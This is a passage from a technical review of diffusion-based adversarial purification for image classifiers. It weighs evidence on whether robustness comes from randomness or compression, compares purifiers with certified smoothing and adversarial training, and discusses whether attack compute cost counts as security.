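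*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result for systems that recognize people by voice. An attack raised one system's error rate from 1.25 to 69.35 percent. Full diffusion purification lowered it to 3.85 percent, and adding the noise without denoising lowered it to 4.05 percent. But the attack targeted the unprotected system. A little noise is often enough to disrupt a perturbation not designed to withstand it, so this comparison provides little evidence about attacks that take the purifier into account.

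### Splitting robust accuracy into two parts

Liu and Wei combine randomness and compression in one equation:

robust accuracy = accuracy when the attacker knows the draws + randomness residual

They call the first term genuine robustness and attribute it to compression. The residual is whatever accuracy the attacker's ignorance of the draws adds. They measured both on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, using PGD on CIFAR-10 and BPDA on ImageNet:

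| Dataset | Hidden draws, one run per gradient | Hidden draws, 15 runs per gradient | Known draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Fixing the draws barely changed clean accuracy, so the low figures in the last column come from the attack. On CIFAR-10, the residual is 48 points when the attacker uses one run per gradient and 36 points with 15 runs, so its size depends on the attack as well as the purifier.

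The equation holds by definition, because the residual is the difference between two measurements. The known-draws figure is also an upper estimate, so it may not all be genuine robustness. Liu and colleagues got 16.80 percent where Liu and Wei got 23.7, with a similar DDPM purifier and the same size of classifier. The step size is a likely reason. Liu and Wei's PGD changed each color value by only about 0.27/255 per step, so its 40 steps could barely cross the allowed range, while Liu and colleagues used steps of 2/255. The ImageNet figure is an even looser upper estimate, because BPDA leaves out how the purifier responds to its input.

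Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that purifiers can gain robustness without relying on hidden noise. They fine-tuned their diffusion models on adversarial perturbations reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96 to 62.11 percent when the attacker didn't know the noise draws. The fine-tuned DDPM and DDIM purifiers were also more robust when the attacker knew the draws, which more randomness alone would not explain.

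### Whether better attacks would remove the rest

One reason to expect further losses is that published robustness fell repeatedly as researchers corrected gradients and chose better attacks. Each earlier figure had also looked like a property of the defense. Kassis and colleagues agree that randomness is what stops ordinary attacks, but they regard this as a weakness of the attacks. Their low-frequency attack brought accuracy close to zero under a limit on visual similarity, so it does not show what would happen at 8/255.

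Within the standard limit, using more computation has helped attacks up to a point. When Liu and colleagues went from 20 steps with 10 draws each to 200 steps with 20 draws each, DiffPure's accuracy dropped from 55.96 to 48.93 percent. *ADBM* started from that stronger setting and found that doubling either number made no measurable difference. Lowering accuracy much further will probably require a different kind of search.

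Liu and Wei suggest that averaging over many more draws might be enough. They used cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) to compare the perturbations that PGD found for different fixed sets of draws. The average similarity was only 0.08. A perturbation averaged over 15 draws had a similarity of 0.17 to one made for the draws used at test time. Across their attacks, robust accuracy was lower when similarity was higher.

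But attacks that average over random draws may have little room for improvement. If the best perturbations for any two sets of draws have a similarity of ρ, their average over unlimited draws has a similarity of √ρ to the best perturbation for a new set. For ρ = 0.08, that is about 0.28. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all pairs of perturbations are equally similar and ignores PGD's sign step, but it suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the draws will always miss most of what would work on a particular run.

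The averaged attack aims to work on as many runs as possible, so a low similarity does not make it a bad attack. Liu and Wei attribute much of the apparent robustness to a mismatch between the attack, which targets the average system, and the evaluation, which tests a single run. A majority vote over many runs largely removes that mismatch, so it should have exposed the weakness if their explanation were right. Yet DiffPure still kept about 48 percent accuracy with votes of 128 purifications, which suggests that the averaged system is itself hard to attack, at least with current methods.

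The evidence so far suggests that the remaining robustness comes from both randomness and compression, but more from randomness. It doesn't settle how much of the robustness from randomness a better attack could remove without knowing the random draws. One useful test would be to rerun the low-frequency search under a strict limit of 8/255. A large drop in majority-vote accuracy would support Kassis and colleagues.

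### Certified denoising

Averaging over noise can provide robustness that no attack will ever remove. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this for randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes over noisy copies of an image, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function. The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote share cannot change by more than a known amount, whatever the classifier does with each copy.

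In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy before it is classified. They choose the diffusion time at which the model's usual noise matches σ, denoise each copy in a single step, and count the classifier's votes. The guarantee still holds, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes, because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one classifier. The proof uses only the vote counts, so a vanished or badly computed gradient cannot inflate the result.

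The table gives their certified results on CIFAR-10 for a classifier that others pretrained on a larger dataset and they fine-tuned on denoised images. A smaller classifier that they trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the same way did about a point better at the two largest distances. The last column gives the largest uniform limit on changes to color values that each L2 distance fully covers.

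| L2 distance | Certified accuracy | Equivalent L-infinity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.3% | 1.2/255 |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 2.3/255 |
| 0.75 | 48.7% | 3.5/255 |
| 1.0 | 35.5% | 4.6/255 |

Covering every perturbation within 8/255 would require guarantees out to an L2 distance of 1.74, well beyond the end of the table, so these guarantees cannot confirm the accuracy that purifiers keep at 8/255. The comparison is closer at an L2 distance of 0.5, where DiffPure kept 75.78 percent accuracy under PGD in Liu and colleagues' tests, about ten points above the certified figure. It is unclear which system is more robust, because the two systems differ and a certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy while an attack gives an upper estimate.

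Guaranteeing robustness over larger distances requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images. The fine-tuned classifier had 91.2 percent clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 but 81.5 percent at σ = 0.5, the noise level used for the last row of the table. The number of copies also limits the guaranteed distance. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that distance is only about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 99.9 percent confidence.

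Carlini and colleagues used about 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. At their reported speed of 825 images a second, certifying one image takes about two minutes on a data-center graphics card, and certifying the full test set of 10,000 takes two weeks. Denoising each copy in a single step keeps the computation manageable. It also gave more accurate labels than the usual series of random denoising steps, which adds new noise at every step and sometimes produces details that belong to another class.

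Kassis and colleagues exclude certified defenses from their tests because of the computation required and because an imperceptible change can exceed the certified distance. The guarantee also does not cover DiffPure as designed, because it purifies each image once and takes no vote.

### Comparison with adversarial training

DiffPure's remaining accuracy is 25 points below that of the best adversarially trained classifier in *ADBM*'s 2024 comparison, which kept 70.72 percent. Newer training methods may have widened that gap. Adversarially trained classifiers are normally deterministic, so an attacker has no random draws to discover. Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier, by contrast, fell to 16.80 percent once the attacker knew its noise.

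Purification and adversarial training also seem to resist attacks differently. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss around images defended by a purifier and found that it rose steeply in the direction of the known-draws attack but only moderately in the direction of the averaged attack. They contrast this with adversarial training, which tends to flatten the loss in every direction, although they did not plot an adversarially trained model.

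The purifiers that come closest to matching adversarial training are themselves trained on adversarial perturbations. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned EDM, a newer type of diffusion model, in this way and reached 69.63 percent accuracy with the larger WRN-70-16 classifier, only about a point below the best adversarially trained one. But they measured this under their lighter attack, with 20 steps and 10 draws. Their other fine-tuned purifiers lost between five and seven points on CIFAR-10 when the attack used 200 steps and 20 draws, and a similar loss would leave EDM at about 63 to 65 percent.

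## Whether the cost of an attack counts as robustness

Liu and colleagues' heavier attack differentiates through the purifier 4,000 times per image, 20 times as often as their lighter one, and finds adversarial examples within the perturbation limit that the lighter attack misses. True robustness depends only on whether such examples exist, but security in practice may also depend on whether an attacker will do the computation needed to find them. A purifier could multiply that computation without removing any adversarial examples, and it is debatable whether this would make the system safer.

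### Ten seconds instead of one

Athalye and colleagues say that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes longer. If an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another that is otherwise equally robust, they don't count the second as more robust. They also reject threat models that artificially cap the attacker's computation, such as at a few thousand attack steps.

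They are right by the definition of robustness. Their example proves less about security, because a delay of ten thousand years would deter attackers even though a delay of ten seconds would not. Their stronger evidence is a defense whose designers had badly misjudged how much computation an attack would take.

That defense resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros to 331 pixels at a random position, which allows 12,528 patterns. Its designers attacked it using a small set of fixed patterns and measured 32.8 percent accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over randomly drawn patterns, without working through all of them. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if all ten runs gave a wrong label.

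Similarly, BPDA required less computation than the PixelDefend designers' own attack and was far more effective. In both cases, the designers had estimated how much computation one method required and treated that as the amount any attack would need.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, agree with Athalye and colleagues. They study purifiers made from image-compression networks and argue that making gradients hard to compute is not genuine robustness, because a well-designed attack with enough resources should still succeed.

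### An attacker with a budget

The best argument for counting the computation an attack requires as robustness is an analogy with cryptography. An attacker with unlimited time could find a 128-bit encryption key by trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ or so possibilities, but the encryption is still considered secure because the search is so difficult. Banks rely on that difficulty, so a defender might ask why a classifier needs to meet a higher standard.

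A classifier can have this kind of security, at least in principle. Suppose a camera signs each photograph with a secret key, and the classifier rejects any photograph whose digital signature does not match its pixels. For every adversarial version of the photograph, some string of bits would be a valid signature, so an adversarial input exists. But an attacker who knows everything about the classifier still cannot find that string in any realistic time, because checking a signature requires only a public key. The system has no robustness against unlimited computation and excellent security against real attackers. (It does nothing about an attacker who owns the camera or can alter the scene in front of it.)

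Much smaller costs can also deter attackers who have a budget. Räber and colleagues' attack on a diffusion purifier took about an hour and a half of graphics-card time per image, or about $3 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per delivered message would not pay that for every message, but might pay it for one image to send to a million people. Someone trying to get past a bank's face recognition would also pay it.

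The cost of an attack does provide real protection, but how much depends on what a successful adversarial image is worth, how often the attacker can reuse it and the price of computing at the time. These factors are not properties of the purifier, and robust accuracy does not measure them.

### The ratio of attack cost to defense cost

The designer of a purifier cannot make an attack require as much computation as they like, whereas a cryptographer can do so by lengthening the key. Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's search while barely slowing down encryption.

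Lee and Kim's attack takes 200 steps with 20 draws per step, so it differentiates through the purifier 4,000 times per image. With checkpointing, each differentiation takes about as much compute as four forward runs (two to run and rerun the purifier, and the equivalent of two for the backward pass). Attacking one image therefore takes about as much compute as 16,000 ordinary purifications, while the defender runs only one.

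Lengthening the chain does not change this ratio:

| Steps in the chain | Defender's network evaluations | Attack cost, in equivalent evaluations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 million | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 16 million | 16,000 |

(*ADBM* gives 400,000 network evaluations for the 100-step purifier. That figure counts one forward run per draw and leaves out the second run and the backward pass.)

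An attacker can try every 14-bit key in about 16,000 guesses. If each guess took as much compute as one purification, the purifier would offer roughly the protection of a 14-bit key. A longer chain would not add any bits, because the defender has to double their own compute to double the attacker's.

The defender also has to spend computation on every image that arrives, while the attacker spends it only on the images they attack. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's purifier takes over 60 minutes to process 100 images on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with half a second for the classifier alone. At that speed, a service that receives a million images a day would need more than 400 such cards to purify them. One card could run the unprotected classifier on the same images in under an hour and a half.

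Majority voting hurts the defender by lowering the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's. Suppose the defender takes a vote over 128 purifications and the attacker runs 100 steps with 128 draws each, as in the larger tests by Kassis and colleagues. The attack then takes about as much compute as 51,200 purifications, which is only 400 times what the defender uses to classify one image.

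The ratio is smaller still for the Langevin purifier of Hill and colleagues. Their attack uses 50 steps with 15 purifications each, or 750 in total. BPDA does not differentiate through the chain, so the backward pass adds little computation. The defender runs 150 purifications for each prediction, so one attack attempt takes about five times as much computation as one prediction. An attack with all five random restarts takes about 25 times as much, not counting the runs that check apparent successes.

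Chaos could in theory make the attacker's work grow much faster than the defender's, as cryptography requires. If gradients grow exponentially with the length of the chain, an attacker might need exponentially many draws to average them, while the defender's computation would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. But BPDA avoids those gradients, and its strength against Hill and colleagues' chaotic purifier leveled off at 20 to 30 draws per step. The defender also cannot lengthen the chain indefinitely, since that would erase the image.

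### What makes attacks cheaper

The figure of 16,000 is the work required by one particular attack. Another attack may succeed with much less, so the work a known attack requires is only an upper estimate of the protection, just as robust accuracy is an upper estimate of robustness. Cryptographers usually cannot prove a lower limit on the attacker's work either, but widely used ciphers have survived decades of attempts to find a shortcut, whereas attackers have already found several for purifiers.

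With the DDIM sampler, *ADBM* found a purifier about as robust with five steps as with 100. Using 100 steps required 20 times as much computation for both purification and attack, without measurably improving robustness. With five steps, the paper describes its attack as requiring computation comparable to AutoAttack's. It concludes that designers may gain nothing by adding steps to complicate an attack, because an attack that uses enough computation can overcome them.

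The attacker can also shorten the chain when the defender does not. Räber and colleagues tested a defense that compresses each image with JPEG 50 times in a row. They attacked it at 8/255 using gradients from different numbers of compression rounds:

| Rounds the attack differentiates | Accuracy of the 50-round defense |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.92% |
| 25 | 65.74% |
| 10 | 58.76% |
| 5 | 43.56% |
| 1 | 7.10% |

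The attack that took the least compute was by far the strongest. A defense with a single round kept 5.50 percent accuracy, so the other 49 rounds added less than two points of measured robustness, although they made the full attack take about 50 times as much compute. Anyone who judged this defense by the full attack, which took far more compute and still failed, would have rated it very highly.

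Lee and Kim saw a milder version of this in diffusion purifiers that repeat the noising and denoising cycle. Their best attack used two cycles against a three-cycle purifier and three against a five-cycle one. The surrogate process saves computation in the same way.

**Transferring images between purifiers.** An attacker can make an adversarial image on one purifier and use it on another. Lee and Kim tested this with two samplers for the same diffusion model:

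| Sampler in the purifier | Accuracy, attack made with DDPM | Accuracy, attack made with DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 44.77% | 46.68% |
| DDIM | 40.51% | 37.15% |

Using the wrong sampler weakened the attack by only two or three points. This suggests that an attacker can substitute a purifier that needs less computation, although this test did not save any. The attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* did save computation by generating its images with a purifier that had only three steps, and those images still fooled DiffPure more than half the time.

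Kassis and colleagues report a speedup of up to 41 times, which they attribute to purifying many copies at once and ending the attack as soon as it succeeds. By their timings, purifying 128 copies in parallel is about 41 times faster even without stopping early. Stopping early should save further time on images where the attack succeeds quickly. Hill and colleagues found that most successful attacks on their purifier succeeded within the first 50 steps, even when they allowed 1,000.

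Kassis and colleagues expect better hardware to make diffusion purifiers more practical. It will also speed up attacks by about the same factor, because the attacker runs the same network as the purifier. In cryptography, by contrast, faster computers tend to help the defender, who can offset each doubling of the attacker's speed by adding one bit to the key.

### What evaluations have cost

Hill and colleagues' attack on the full CIFAR-10 test set took two and a half days on four consumer RTX 2070 Super GPUs, or about 86 seconds of GPU time per image. If that figure covers only one of their five restarts, as seems likely from the wording, the whole evaluation took about seven minutes of GPU time per image. They describe the attack as close to the limit of what widely available hardware can do.

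Räber and colleagues attacked 64 ImageNet images in two days on two A100s, which are data-center GPUs, or 16 images per GPU per day. Each image took more than 60 times as much GPU time as the 86 seconds Hill and colleagues needed, on much faster hardware. The images were larger, and the attack differentiated through the purifier instead of using BPDA. To make the attack feasible, Räber and colleagues used a weakened version of Lee and Kim's purifier with nine diffusion steps.

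Part of that time was spent on measurement, because they tested the complete defense after each of the 100 attack steps, which an attacker would not need to do. If each test used the full-length purifier at the speed they report for it, the 100 tests would take an hour per image on an RTX 3090.

The attack lowered accuracy on the 64 images from 100 percent at the start to an average of 28.1 percent over its second half. Only nine images (14.1 percent) were never misclassified during the attack. Adjusted for the purifier's errors on clean images, the 28.1 percent average corresponds to about 20 percent robust accuracy at 8/255.

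The experiment that took them the most computing time failed. They trained a U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, to imitate the diffusion purifier so that they could use the U-Net's gradients on the backward pass. This took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, mostly because they needed many purified images for training. On 100 images at 8/255, accuracy was 69 percent under attack and 68 percent without an attack.

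At 64/255, a very large perturbation, accuracy was 12 percent under the U-Net attack and 27 percent under random noise. Räber and colleagues conclude that the U-Net's gradients contained no usable signal. The 15-point gap suggests that the gradients contained a little, but not enough for an attack at normal perturbation limits. Räber and colleagues suspect that the U-Net could not reproduce the purifier's large random variation, and they did not try again because of the cost.

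At the assumed price of $2 an hour, the two-day attack cost about $190 and the failed experiment about $4,000. An attacker would pay far less, because an evaluator needs hundreds of images, several purifiers and repeated runs, while an attacker may need only one image that works. A high cost per image can therefore stop an academic evaluation long before it stops a determined attacker.

### How cost weakens the evidence

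Even if the computation an attack requires gave users some protection, it would also make that protection harder to measure. Evaluators reduce computation mainly by testing fewer images and running weaker attacks, which cause different kinds of error.

A small test set adds random error, which can make a purifier look better or worse than it is. For two purifiers with robust accuracy near 40 percent, tested on separate random samples, the difference has to exceed the following amounts before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95 percent level):

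| Images per purifier | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 17 points |
| 256 | 8.5 points |
| 512 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |

Testing both purifiers on the same images reduces these thresholds, but researchers often compare figures from different papers. Most evaluations of diffusion purifiers use 256 or 512 images, and many of the reported improvements are smaller than six points. Compression networks process an image in a fraction of a second, so Räber and colleagues could use 50,000 images for most of their tests on them, but only 64 for their gradient attack on the diffusion purifier.

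Repeated runs would show how much of a difference is noise, but they take even more computation. Kassis and colleagues say that the computation required "poses no limitation in practice", but elsewhere in the paper they say that error bars would have taken too much of it. They also left MimicDiffusion out of their low-frequency attack for lack of time, and chose the number of draws on ImageNet partly by how many fit on one graphics card.

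Weak attacks are a more serious problem because they can only make a purifier look too robust. Räber and colleagues' results for CRDR, one of the compression networks, show how large the error can be. CRDR has a setting that controls how much realistic detail it adds when it rebuilds an image. With that setting high, they ran PGD for different numbers of steps on 5,000 ImageNet images:

| PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
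|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Stopping the attack after ten steps would have overstated robustness at 4/255 by at least 17 points. An evaluator can discover this because CRDR takes little compute. Räber and colleagues compare CRDR's ten-step result with Lee and Kim's 20-step results for diffusion purifiers on ImageNet and call the robustness comparable. The comparison doesn't show whether the diffusion purifiers would also lose half their accuracy under 400 steps.

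Comparisons of this kind favor purifiers that need more computation. If two purifiers are equally robust and evaluators use the same amount of computation to attack each, the slower one is attacked with fewer steps or fewer random draws, so it scores higher. Its designers may then attribute the difference to better purification.

Evaluators also try fewer attacks when each one takes a lot of computation, although finding a good adaptive attack usually takes trial and error. Räber and colleagues could run five or six attacks on some of their compression networks. One network, Hyperprior, kept 78.84 percent accuracy at 4/255 under PGD with its own gradients, almost exactly its accuracy on clean images. With gradients from a U-Net trained to imitate it, accuracy fell to 0.98 percent. They tried the U-Net attack on the diffusion purifier once and stopped when it failed. They left diffusion-based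 compression out of the study because it required too much computation, although they consider it the most realistic kind and expect realism to make a purifier harder to attack.

Evaluators could show how attack computation affects robust accuracy by reporting accuracy at several levels of computation, as the CRDR table does. If accuracy is still falling at the highest level, the final figure partly reflects how much computation the evaluator used. A designer can also publish a short-chain version of a purifier alongside the full one. *ADBM* did this with its five-step purifiers, which were short enough to test with 200 attack steps and exact gradients.
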